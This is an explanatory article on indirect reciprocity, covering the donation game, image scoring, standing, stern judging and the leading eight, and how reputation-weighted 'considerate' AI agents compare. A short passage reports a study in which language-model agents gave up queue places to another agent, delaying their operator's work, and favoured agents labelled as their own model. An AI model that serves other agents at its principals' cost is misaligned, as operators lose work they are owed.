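# Indirect reciprocity and AI agents that treat strangers according to reputation

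## How help to strangers can depend on reputation

Indirect reciprocity means helping people because of how they have treated others. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why people cooperate with strangers they may never meet again. For example, Ada helps Ben, and Dan, who has never dealt with Ada, helps her because he heard about it. In the more familiar direct reciprocity, one person helps another, who later returns the favour, so each needs to remember only their own dealings. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes indirect reciprocity as drawing on a group's collective memory.

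The biologist Robert Trivers set out the theory of direct reciprocity in 1971. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden introduced "good standing", a status that people keep by helping others who have it too. A year later the biologist Richard Alexander argued in *The Biology of Moral Systems* that indirect reciprocity grows out of direct reciprocity when there is an interested audience. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) proposed image scoring, a rule that judges people only by whether they helped, and the modelling literature grew quickly from there. Marietta Leina's doctoral thesis, which compares good standing and image scoring experimentally, traces the two mechanisms to these same authors.

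A later review, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), describes why both economists and biologists were interested in the subject. Economists saw one-off dealings between anonymous partners replacing long associations among neighbours and relatives, and wanted to know how far reputation could substitute for personal acquaintance. On eBay, for example, buyers and sellers rate each other and anyone can read the ratings. Biologists wanted to know why humans, unlike bees or ants, cooperate so much with non-relatives.

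People who have just received help are also more likely to help somebody else. Nowak and Sigmund call this "upstream" reciprocity. It is easier to exploit because donors help based on whether they were recently helped, not on whether the recipient has helped others. Everything below concerns "downstream" reciprocity, in which donors decide based on the recipient's record.

### The donation game

Theorists study the mechanism with a simple model called the donation game. A donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Helping is called cooperation, and refusing is called defection. Suppose b is 5 and c is 1. If two people help each other, each gains 4. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 5. If neither helps, both get nothing. A player is always better off by 1 for refusing, whatever the other does, but two players who refuse do worse than two who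 help.

Repeated meetings between the same two players can deter cheating, because a cheat loses the partner's future help. Models of indirect reciprocity exclude this solution by assuming that any two players meet at most once, so the victim cannot retaliate.

Suppose Ada meets Ben, who has a good reputation, and refuses to help him, which saves her 1. Cora sees this and marks Ada as bad. Later, Dan has the chance to help Ada, but he checks her reputation and refuses, so she misses out on the 5 she would otherwise have received. Refusing to help Ben has left Ada 4 worse off, even though Ben did nothing to retaliate.

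Cora judged Ada using an assessment rule, which assigns a good or bad reputation based on an observed act. Dan used an action rule, which determines whether a donor helps based on reputations. His rule was to help people with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, which makes him a discriminator. An assessment rule and an action rule together form a social norm.

The figure of 5 for a lost reputation is the right average, and does not depend on Ada needing help exactly once in the story. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) derive it in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* for a population of discriminators in which everyone agrees about everyone's reputation and a donor's old reputation does not affect the new one. Let A be the long-run advantage of a good reputation over a bad one. In each round a player is equally likely to be recipient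 or donor. A recipient with a good reputation collects 5 more than one with a bad reputation, and the difference in reputation carries over to the next round. After a donor acts, observers assign a new reputation, and the old advantage disappears. So A = ½(5 + A), which gives A = 5. In general the advantage is exactly b.

Helping therefore benefits a donor when it raises her chance of a good reputation by more than c/b, which is one fifth here. The same threshold applies when donors don't always know a recipient's record. If the next donor knows Ada's record only with probability q, refusing to help still saves Ada 1 for certain but loses her 5q on average, so helping is worthwhile only if q exceeds one fifth. Nowak and Sigmund give the general condition as q > c/b and compare it with Hamilton's rule for help among relatives, in which genetic relatedness takes the place of q.

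### Orders of norm, and the ways a judgement goes wrong

Dan refused Ada. What should observers now think of Dan?

Under a first-order norm, observers consider only the act. Dan withheld help, so he is bad, and the next discriminator who meets him will refuse to help him. A second-order norm also considers the recipient's reputation, which allows justified refusal. Because Ada was bad, Dan can turn her away and stay good. Stern judging and the simplest version of standing are second-order norms. A third-order norm adds the donor's earlier reputation, so observers might excuse Dan only if he had been good before.

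The number of possible rules grows quickly. If reputations can only be "good" or "bad", Nowak and Sigmund count 4 first-order assessment rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. Combining those 256 with the 16 possible action rules makes 4,096 norms. More elaborate rules also require more information, which is a practical difficulty with justified refusal. An observer must know about Ada's past to judge whether Dan was justified, and about Ben's past to judge whether Ada deserved her reputation.

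Glynatsi and colleagues assume public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of each person. Under private assessment, observers form their own opinions, which can differ. Private assessment is the more natural assumption when only a few people witness each act, but the mathematics is much harder.

Mistakes enter at three points along the chain from Ada to Dan:

- An execution error happens when Ada means to help Ben and fails, perhaps because she has nothing to give.
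- A perception error happens when Cora mistakes the act, for instance taking a refusal for help. Defectors have a reason to encourage this.
- An assessment error happens when Cora sees the act correctly and then assigns the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes.

Under public assessment, the model tolerates a fair amount of error. If observers make assessment errors with probability m, helping a good recipient improves the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2m instead of by 1. With b = 5 and c = 1, helping still benefits the donor as long as m is below 0.4. Glynatsi and colleagues give a condition for simple standing and stern judging that covers all three types of error, though the only perception errors it counts are refusals mistaken for help. If each type occurs one time in ten, the benefit must be at least about 1.54 times the cost, whereas without errors it only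 has to exceed the cost. These figures assume that when an opinion is mistaken, everyone shares it. Under private assessment, an error can also make observers disagree with each other.

A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, its followers do better than those of any rare alternative. This matters even if the players don't calculate their gains, because successful behaviour spreads when others inherit, imitate or learn it. Universal refusal to help is also evolutionarily stable, because where nobody helps, a good reputation brings no benefit and a lone helper only loses by helping.

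### A weight on other people's welfare

A discriminator in the donation game can be entirely selfish. Ada helps Ben to protect her own income, not because he gains 5. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has produced a different account of help, in which the recipient's gain counts directly towards the helper's objective.

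That work began as an attempt to prevent side effects. A robot rewarded only for reaching the far side of a room will break a vase in its way, because the reward contains nothing about vases. One remedy is to penalise every large change to its surroundings. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), suggest supplementing such penalties by considering the other agents present. Their program calculates what its own reward would be if it changed places with another agent, and uses the result to estimate what that agent stands to gain or lose.

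Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, wrote the idea down in a more general form. One agent learns how to act; when it has finished, others have to live with the state in which it leaves the world. On its final step the agent receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where r₁ is its ordinary reward for that step and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a guess at how well others can expect to do from that state, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and γ discounts the future. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 0 the agent is oblivious to everyone else. With α₁ at 0 it disregards its own reward altogether.

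With α₁ fixed at 1, the only remaining parameter is the considerateness weight, w. The agent maximises its own reward plus w times the effect on the other person. In the donation game, it helps when 5w > 1, or w > 1/5. This threshold is c/b, as Ada's was, but hers applied to how likely she was to lose future help, and this one applies to how much the recipient's gain counts.

One experiment in *Be Considerate* illustrates the thresholds. Two agents in a simulated workshop each need the only key, and the first may leave without returning it. The totals are negative because each step subtracts a point.

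| Weight on the second agent | First agent's total | Second agent's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From there up to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 and saves the second 90, so it will return the key if it puts any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's payoff. With a weight above 1, the first agent also waits and lets the second go ahead, but it then loses 8 and the second gains 8, so their combined payoff doesn't change. A very small amount of consideration therefore does nearly all the good available in this example, largely because the first agent loses so little by returning the key.

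The same framework lets an agent give each person a separate weight. In another example, the shortest way to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 0 walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 to build a fence that keeps out another walker, because it counts the owner's loss of 20 as 200.

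All this assumes that the agent can estimate others' gains and losses and put them on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have solved neither problem.

### Making the weight depend on reputation

An agent that uses separate weights for different people can base those weights on reputation. The fixed w becomes a function w(R), where R is the other person's reputation, and w is higher for a good reputation than for a bad one. For example, w might be 0.5 for people with a good reputation and 0.1 for people with a bad one. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, this agent is a discriminator, because it values a good recipient's gain at 2.5 and helps, but values a bad recipient's gain at 0.5 and refuses.

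However, the agent acts as a discriminator only at those stakes, whereas the standard model's discriminator does not adjust to the stakes. If the benefit rises to 20, the bad recipient's gain counts for 2 and the agent helps everybody. If the benefit stays at 5 and the cost rises to 3, it helps nobody. Reputation changes the decision only when c/b lies between the two weights. If the gap between the weights is modest, everyone can still get help that has a low cost and a large benefit, but if the weight for recipients with bad reputations is zero, they get no help.

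Giving someone a low weight can also lead an agent to harm them, not just refuse to help. In the donation game, a person with a bad reputation at worst receives no gift, but in the garden, a weight of zero led the agent to trample flowers. Unless something else restrains it, an agent that gives less weight to people with bad reputations will take less trouble both to help them and to avoid harming them. One of the formulas in *Be Considerate* separates the two by penalising the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, without rewarding it for making them better off. A designer could in principle keep that penalty the same for everyone and let only the extra help vary with reputation.

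Alamdari and colleagues warn that differential weights could systematise unfair decisions as readily as fair ones, and that someone could deliberately set a weight to reduce another's wellbeing. In a later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) propose setting unequal weights by need, with larger coefficients for those who can expect the least. Reputation-based weights may well be smaller for the worse off, since people whom others refuse to help will tend to be among them.

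For the recipient, most of the theory of indirect reciprocity carries over to such an agent. Ada loses 5 whether Dan is a person protecting his own reputation or an assistant that puts a low weight on people like her. If enough of the help she needs comes from donors of either kind, she has the same incentive to behave well and is just as exposed to Cora's mistakes.

The analogy does not hold for the donor. Players in the donation game take turns giving and receiving, and they benefit from giving because they may receive help later. An AI assistant does not need to earn help in return. A good reputation has no value to it in the sense of the equation above, so reputational incentives alone would never lead it to help anyone. It helps because of the weight, which comes from training. Refusing to help people with bad reputations is usually defended on the grounds that discriminators keep defectors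 from taking over. That defence does not automatically apply to an AI assistant, because an assistant with the same weight on everyone would keep helping without this protection. Its designers would need some other reason to lower the weight for people with bad reputations, such as the effect on how people treat one another.

Developers can give agents a stake in their own reputation. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) train programs whose reputation feeds into their reward, so they learn to cooperate partly to be well thought of. This is much closer to Ada's position. A considerateness weight, by contrast, would work just as well if nobody ever formed an opinion of the agent.

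Existing language models sometimes give help that earns them nothing obvious. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five models in simulated workplaces with other AI agents and found that each would comfort another agent or give something up for it in at least some settings. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was monitoring conversations for abuse, it intervened less often when doing so meant leaving more of the other conversations unreviewed. That is roughly how an agent with a considerateness weight would behave. The help also depended on who the recipient appeared to be. In one setting, Claude gave resources to a GPT model labelled as Claude 51% of the time, and to a Claude model labelled as GPT 15% of the time. This is not evidence of indirect reciprocity, because the labels described the recipient's identity rather than its past conduct.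 Cassel and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether concern for the recipient caused any of the behaviour.

In one of their experiments, agents gave up places in a computing queue so that a colleague's jobs could run, which delayed their own work for an operator. When an assistant is generous, the loss falls largely on the people it works for, whereas in the donation game Ada gives up 1 of her own.

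## Image scoring, which judges people only by whether they helped

Observers need very little information to use image scoring. Cora has to notice whether Ada helped, but she doesn't need to know whom Ada refused or why. Nowak and Sigmund built their 1998 model on this rule, and much of the later work on reputation started from the rule's weaknesses.

### The model and its simulations

Every player starts with a score of 0. The score rises by one each time the player helps as a donor and falls by one each time the player refuses. Receiving help doesn't change it. In the simulations, scores stay between −5 and +5.

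Each player also has a fixed threshold, k, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. A player with k = −5 helps everybody, and one with k = +6 helps nobody because no score goes that high. Nowak and Sigmund call a strategy cooperative if its k is 0 or lower, because a player using it will help newcomers, who start with a score of 0.

Their first simulation had 100 players with random thresholds, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. In each generation the program drew 125 random pairs of donor and recipient, so each player had 2.5 interactions on average. Players then left offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring inherited the threshold but not the score. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of 0.

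That population stayed cooperative because offspring always copied their parents. Nowak and Sigmund then let one offspring in a thousand take a random threshold instead, and raised the number of pairs to 300. The population now cycled, as discriminators displaced defectors, unconditional helpers gradually replaced discriminators, and defectors returned by exploiting the unconditional helpers.

Unconditional helpers can spread without any advantage. Once the defectors are gone and everybody has a good score, a discriminator helps everyone and earns the same as an unconditional helper. The shares of the two types then drift at random, sometimes until there are too few discriminators to stop the next defector. When Nowak and Sigmund left unconditional helpers out of the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer.

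They calculated how many discriminators are needed to stop defectors from taking over, using a simpler model with only two scores, good and bad, where a player is good if she helped the last time she was a donor. Suppose that players live for two rounds, b is 5 and c is 1. If discriminators make up more than 40% of a population without defectors, a few invading defectors die out immediately. If they make up less than 25%, the defectors take over. Between these figures, the defectors multiply at first by exploiting unconditional helpers, but die out once those helpers become scarce, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before. Defectors therefore do better by invading rarely, because frequent failed invasions keep pushing the share of discriminators back up, while a long period without invasions gives it time to drift below 25%.

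All these results assume that everybody knows everybody's score. Nowak and Sigmund also ran a version with private assessment, in which about ten random onlookers saw each interaction and only they and the recipient updated their opinion of the donor. Players assigned a score of 0 to anyone they knew nothing about. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so in large groups defectors met many donors who knew nothing about their past behavior.

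### How much donors need to know

The two-score model also gives the condition that q, the chance of knowing a recipient's score, must exceed c/b. In this model, a discriminator who doesn't know a recipient's score assumes it is good.

Imagine a single defector among discriminators. In each round she is equally likely to be donor or recipient. She saves c every time she is the donor. Like everyone else she starts with a good score, and she keeps it until her first turn as donor, so for a while her defection costs her nothing. From then on she loses b whenever she is the recipient and the donor knows her score. If there is a constant chance of another round, and players live for N rounds on average, the discriminators earn more than she does when

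bq · (N − 1)/(N + 1) > c

For very long lives the fraction approaches 1, and the condition becomes q > c/b. For shorter lives donors have to know more of the scores. With b = 5 and c = 1, the average life has to exceed 1.5 rounds if donors know every score, 2.3 rounds if they know half, and 9 rounds if they know a quarter, while no lifetime is long enough if they know only one fifth.

Nowak and Sigmund also let discriminators' tendency to trust unknown recipients evolve. More trusting discriminators outcompeted less trusting ones, provided that discriminators as a whole made up more than c/b of the population. Nowak and Sigmund compare a first act of help, which earns a good score, to an entrance fee.

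The condition on q is seriously limited because it only compares discriminators with defectors. It doesn't guarantee that discriminators can do as well as people who help everybody.

### Refusing a defector costs the refuser

Image scoring is a first-order norm, so Dan gets a bad score for refusing Ada even though her own score was bad. He would have done better to help her, because refusing saves him 1 but loses him 5 when the next discriminator who knows his score refuses him.

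Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein made this objection in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). A donor's future income depends on his own score, which depends only on whether he helps. They concluded that a rational player would pay attention to his own score and ignore the recipient's. The objection is now standard teaching material, and lecture slides from ICTS (2025), a research institute in Bengaluru, present it directly after the original model.

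Nowak and Sigmund had in fact simulated players who looked only at their own scores, and fewer than 0.1% of their interactions were cooperative. If nobody looks at the recipient's score, a good score earns nothing and there is no reason to maintain one. So each player has an incentive to stop discriminating, but the incentive exists only as long as enough others continue. (Players who took both scores into account did much better, cooperating in 55% to 80% of interactions depending on the version.)

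Leimar and Hammerstein suspected that image scoring did so well in the original simulations because of genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a strategy is, which matter most in small populations. They simulated a population spread over separate islands to examine the role of drift. Selection eliminated image scoring unless drift was very strong or helpers gave up very little. The original simulations had used a single isolated population of at most 100 players, in which helpers gave up a tenth of what recipients gained.

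### How execution errors accumulate

So far, every attempt to help has succeeded. Now suppose that each attempt fails with probability e because of an execution error. Suppose also that everyone is a discriminator who knows every score, and that each player acts once as donor and once as recipient in every round.

A donor finishes the round with a good score only if the recipient had a good score and the help didn't fail. If g is the share of players with good scores, then

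next round's g = (1 − e) · g

If e = 0.05 and everybody starts out good, the share is 95% after one round, about 60% after 10 and 8% after 50.

In a population of 100, the first round leaves about five people with undeserved bad scores. In the second round, five donors meet them, refuse to help, and get bad scores themselves. About five of the other 95 donors try to help and fail. The original five can recover by helping somebody with a good score, but by then five other people have bad scores because of them. Each bad score produces one new bad score in the next round, fresh accidents add to the total, and nothing reduces it. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, derive the same result: discriminators who look only at the last act always end up helping nobody, however rare the errors are.

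Ignorance slows the decline, because a donor who doesn't know that a recipient is bad helps him and gets a good score. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) gives a formula for the long-run share of good scores. In a population of discriminators with e = 0.05, the share is about 90% if donors know half of the scores, 66% if they know nine tenths, and zero if they know them all. Unconditional helpers have a similar effect. If they make up a fifth of the population, 79% of players have good scores even when donors know every score.

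Unconditional helpers also earn more than the discriminators around them, and the same work by Brandt and Sigmund shows why. Let F be the amount by which an unconditional helper out-earns a defector. A discriminator then out-earns a defector by

F · (1 − q + qg)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of recipients whom the discriminator tries to help, so a discriminator in effect helps part of the time. Donors do best by always helping if F is positive and by never helping if F is negative. Discriminators can tie with the others, but they never do better than both as long as some scores are bad and donors know some of them.

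For players with long lives, F is zero when discriminators make up c/(bq(1 − e)) of the population. With b = 5, c = 1, full information and e = 0.05, that is about 21%. Above this level, unconditional helpers increase relative to discriminators, whose share falls towards 21%. At 21% all three types earn the same, and a small random drop in the discriminators' share is enough to let defectors take over.

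### The dispute over whether image scoring can survive errors

In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) had already concluded from a slightly different model that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once execution errors are possible. Like Leimar and Hammerstein, they preferred standing, under which Dan could refuse Ada without losing his good reputation.

Brandt and Sigmund (2004) replied in *The Logic of Reprobation* with simulations in which each player kept its own opinion of every other player. They agreed that standing was better by most measures, but found that image scoring could sustain cooperation despite errors, through a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers. They also found that the result could depend on how the number of interactions per player was distributed.

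Panchanathan and Boyd had assumed that after every round there is the same chance of another. Brandt and Sigmund got their stable mixture when the number of rounds was fixed in advance or varied around a typical value, as Fishman had also found for a fixed number in 2003. The difference matters because refusing to help in the last round of a player's life does the player no harm, since no later donor can hold it against them. If everybody starts at the same time with a good score, bad scores build up over the rounds. Discriminators therefore do much of their refusing late in life, when a bad score has little time left to hurt them, while unconditional helpers bear the burden of helping to the end. When lifetimes have a fixed length, this advantage keeps discriminators numerous enough to repel defectors. It disappears when the chance of another round is constant, because an old player then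 has as much to lose from a bad score as a young one.

The stable mixture also depends on everyone starting together. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image-scoring and moral hazard*, thought it unlikely in nature, where players would join a population one at a time. A young player then meets as many people with bad scores as an old one does, so refusals no longer come mainly at the end of life, and defectors win however the number of rounds is distributed. This result strengthens Panchanathan and Boyd's case on the central question.

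However, they found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can resist defectors if people get to know more of the population as they grow older, provided that players are well enough informed on average. Discriminators then recognise more bad scores late in life, so they again refuse more often when refusing harms them less. Brandt and Sigmund point out that this implies people should become less generous with age.

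Berger and Grüne question a different assumption, that donors look only at the last act. In their model, a donor sees a random sample of the recipient's past acts and tolerates a certain number of refusals. The donor still doesn't need to know who the recipient refused, so this remains a first-order norm. If donors look at two acts and forgive one refusal, the long-run rate of help with e = 0.05 is 94.7%, almost as high as the 95% that people who always tried to help would achieve. The cascade doesn't start because one accidental refusal no longer ruins anyone's reputation.

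However, such a population is stable only for some ratios of cost to benefit. With a sample of two acts and 5% errors, Berger and Grüne's condition holds only if the cost of helping is between about 10% and 19% of the benefit. Below that range, unconditional helpers can invade. Above it, stricter donors can invade because they save more by refusing than they lose in reputation. Larger samples make other ranges possible, although some of these are extremely narrow when errors are rare. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cost is 20% of the benefit, so a donor who forgave nothing would earn slightly more than the tolerant majority.

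## Standing, stern judging and shunning, which also ask who was helped

Suppose Bob has a bad reputation because he refused to help somebody with a good one. Ann refuses to help Bob, and Carl helps him. Under image scoring, Ann gets a bad reputation, as Dan did for refusing Ada, and Carl gets a good one.

Second-order norms also take Bob's reputation into account. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) compared image scoring with three second-order rules. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each.

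| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient (Carl) | Refuses a bad recipient (Ann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under all four rules, observers judge donors who meet a good recipient in the same way, so the rules differ only in how observers judge Ann and Carl. Under simple standing, neither has done anything wrong, because the only way to get a bad reputation is to refuse someone good. Under stern judging, Ann is good for refusing Bob and Carl is bad for helping him. Although Carl gave something up to help, observers think as badly of him as if he had refused someone good. The reasoning is that a bad reputation doesn't deter people if enough others will help them anyway. Under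 shunning, observers condemn both Ann and Carl, so anyone who meets Bob gets a bad reputation whatever they do.

Motives don't matter under any of these rules. If Ann refuses to help Bob, who has a bad reputation, she gets a good reputation under simple standing and stern judging even if she would have refused anybody. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd described standing as a strategy that needs information about intent. The table uses the recipient's reputation in place of that information.

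The rules also give Carl different incentives. If b = 5 and c = 1 again, everyone else is a discriminator and there are no errors, a good reputation is worth 5. Under image scoring, helping Bob leaves Carl 4 better off than refusing, because he gives up 1 and avoids losing 5. Helping leaves him 1 worse off under simple standing, where he keeps his good reputation either way, and under shunning, where he loses it either way. Under stern judging it leaves him 6 worse off, because he gives up 1 and also loses the reputation he would have kept by refusing.

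### The leading eight

In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched all 4,096 third-order norms for those that are evolutionarily stable and keep cooperation high even when donors sometimes fail to help and observers sometimes report the wrong reputation. Only eight assessment rules met both conditions, each with its own action rule. They became known as the "leading eight", and later theorists have used them as their main reference point.

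A third-order assessment rule has eight entries, one for each combination of the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act. The leading eight have five entries in common, which express four principles:

- Maintain cooperation: a good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
- Identify defectors: any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes or stays bad.
- Allow justified refusal: a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
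- Forgive those who help again: a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) summed these up in *The leading eight* by saying that a successful norm must be nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. The remaining three entries can each be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
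|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

If Carl started out with a good reputation, he keeps it under four of these norms and loses it under the other four. Cooperation can therefore be stable whether or not a norm condemns people who help someone with a bad reputation. Under all eight norms, though, Ann can refuse Bob and keep her good reputation. She can't under image scoring or shunning, which is why neither is on the list.

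Under all eight norms, donors should help good recipients, and good donors should refuse bad ones. The action rules differ only in what a bad donor should do when she meets a bad recipient. She should help under standing and consistent standing, because refusing would leave her bad, and refuse under the other six.

### Why these norms are stable

Under public assessment, a rare individual can't change how everyone else assigns reputations. She can only choose whom to help, so a norm is stable if nobody gains by departing from its action rule. Glynatsi and colleagues turn this into an exact test. For each of the four pairings of a good or bad donor with a good or bad recipient, they multiply how much helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by the value of that reputation. A norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if this product is greater than c in every pairing where the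 norm requires helping and less than c in every pairing where it requires refusing.

Second-order norms ignore the donor's own reputation, which leaves two pairings to check, and among discriminators a good reputation is worth exactly b. Let G be the gain in the chance of a good reputation from helping a good recipient, and H the gain from helping a bad one. The norm is stable if

G · b > c and H · b < c

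Image scoring fails because observers ignore the recipient, so G and H are the same number, which can't be both above and below c/b. No other first-order norm can pass either, and the best any of them can do is tie. For example, if b = 5, c = 1 and observers overlook 80% of refusals, helping raises the chance of a good reputation by one fifth, which is worth exactly the 1 it costs. Discriminating then does as well as any other strategy, but no better.

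Without errors, G is 1 under simple standing, stern judging and shunning. H is 0 under simple standing and shunning, and −1 under stern judging. All three norms therefore pass whenever b is greater than c. Ohtsuki and Iwasa had reached a matching result in 2007, using a different method, in *Global analyses of evolutionary dynamics and exhaustive search for social norms*. They followed populations of discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors under all 16 second-order assessment rules, and found that discriminators were stable under only these three, while defectors eventually invaded under the other 13.

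Errors make the condition stricter. Let p be the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, e the chance that an attempt to help fails, and m the chance of an assessment error. Suppose Ann meets a good recipient.

1. If she helps, observers judge her good with probability 1 − m.
2. If she refuses, they judge her good with probability m when they see the refusal correctly, and 1 − m when they take it for help. The difference between helping and refusing is (1 − p)(1 − 2m).
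3. Her attempt to help succeeds only with probability 1 − e. This scales down her expected cost and her expected gain in reputation equally, so it makes no difference to the comparison.
4. Other donors' attempts to help her fail just as often, so a good reputation is worth (1 − e)b to her instead of b.

Trying to help therefore pays if (1 − p)(1 − 2m)(1 − e)b > c, or

b/c > 1 / [(1 − p)(1 − e)(1 − 2m)]

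This is Glynatsi and colleagues' condition for stern judging. With perception errors of 10%, execution errors of 5% and assessment errors of 5%, the right-hand side is 1/(0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90), so the benefit must exceed about 1.30 times the cost. Assessment errors count double because they both deny helpers the reputation they earned and give it to people who refused.

Simple standing has the same threshold as stern judging, since the two norms differ only over bad recipients, and refusing to help them is the better choice under both. By the same test, shunning has this threshold too. But the test only compares the reputations that two acts bring, so a norm can pass it even when hardly anyone has a good reputation. Under shunning, most members of a population of discriminators end up bad in Santos and colleagues' model, so they refuse each other most of the time and nobody gains by behaving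 differently.

Third-order norms can lower the threshold below 1.30 by making reputations last longer. Under staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps the reputation she had. This makes a bad reputation harder to lose, so a good one is worth more than b. With the same error rates, the threshold for staying is about 1.19 according to Glynatsi and colleagues' formulas. They found that staying tolerates errors over a wider range than any other member of the leading eight.

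More lenient norms are stable only when the benefit of helping is larger. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) describe a "secondary sixteen", the only other fully cooperative norms that remain stable when errors are rare and each act has a fixed verdict. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient, and observers still forgive her. A good donor has to help in the same situation, which reduces her payoff by c, so a good reputation is worth b − c instead of b. Helping is worthwhile only if b − c is greater than c, so b must be more than twice c.

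Glynatsi and colleagues also let donors give up some of their own payoff to harm a recipient. If a norm requires good donors to punish bad recipients this way, a good reputation is worth b plus the harm it averts, so donors have more incentive to help. Such a norm is stable only if observers think less of donors who merely refuse to help bad recipients, so Ann, who only turned Bob away, could lose her good reputation for not harming him.

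All these calculations assume that donors know each recipient's reputation. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, relax this assumption for rare newcomers, who sometimes judge recipients by the average reputation of the residents instead. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and 2% errors, the number of stable cooperative norms rises from 25 when newcomers never stereotype to 60 when they always do. Eight of the added norms are as cooperative as the leading eight and use the same assessment rules, but differ in how bad donors treat bad recipients. The residents in the model never stereotype, and the added norms survive because newcomers who might have displaced them now misjudge whom to help, so the result is not a point in favour of stereotyping.

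### Why stern judging did so well in simulations

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between norms in 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe started with a single assessment rule, drawn at random from the 256 third-order rules, and its members copied the strategies of those who earned most. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict. The tribe with higher average earnings tended to win, and the loser's rule then shifted towards the winner's, one entry at a time. They ran this 500 times for each value of b, allowing 9,000 generations for the tribes to settle down. Stern judging emerged at every value and under every type of conflict they tried. The rules could also take the donor's earlier reputation into account, but stern judging does not.

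Pacheco and colleagues attribute this success to simplicity. Under stern judging, one move always earns the donor a good reputation and the other a bad one, whoever the recipient is. When the recipient is bad, either move earns the donor a good reputation under simple standing, and either earns a bad one under shunning. Stern judging also lets anyone lose or recover a good reputation with a single act.

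They see support in a study of online trade, which found that publishing a seller's full feedback history produced no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating. This is some evidence that simple records are enough, but it has little bearing on stern judging, because a rating on a trading site doesn't usually depend on the reputation of the person the seller dealt with.

The stability condition is the same for stern judging and simple standing, so it can't explain why stern judging beats simple standing. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the size of the penalty for departing from the norm matters more. They compared each norm's followers with people using each of the 15 other possible action rules, and found that departing from stern judging lowered a person's payoff more on average. Carl, for example, ended up 6 worse off for helping Bob under stern judging, but only 1 worse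 off under simple standing.

The penalty for helping Bob matters because it limits the spread of unconditional helpers, who make it easier for defectors to invade. Simple standing leaves almost nobody with a bad reputation, so these helpers can spread by drift, as they did under image scoring. Santos and colleagues found that this drift mattered most in small populations. With b = 5 and c = 1, stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size they examined, and simple standing caught up only as populations became large. Oddly, simple standing did better when donors more often failed to help or observers more often assigned the wrong reputation. Those errors gave some recipients bad reputations. Discriminators refused to help them, while unconditional helpers kept helping and so received lower payoffs.

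Stern judging leads in that model partly because it sustains cooperation whichever label people reward. Santos and colleagues included a strategy of helping only people labelled bad. When a population adopts this strategy under stern judging, nearly everybody ends up labelled bad and nearly everybody helps, because anyone who helps a bad recipient is labelled bad in turn. A population of 50 spent about half its time in this state. None of the other rules works equally well with the labels swapped. This is less of an advantage outside a model, where people already know what "good" means.

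In the tribal simulations, one witness judged each act and the whole tribe adopted the verdict. Stern judging depends heavily on this shared verdict, because two observers who disagree about Bob will disagree about Ann whether she helps him or refuses. Under simple standing, they would at least agree about her if she helped.

### Judging with probabilities

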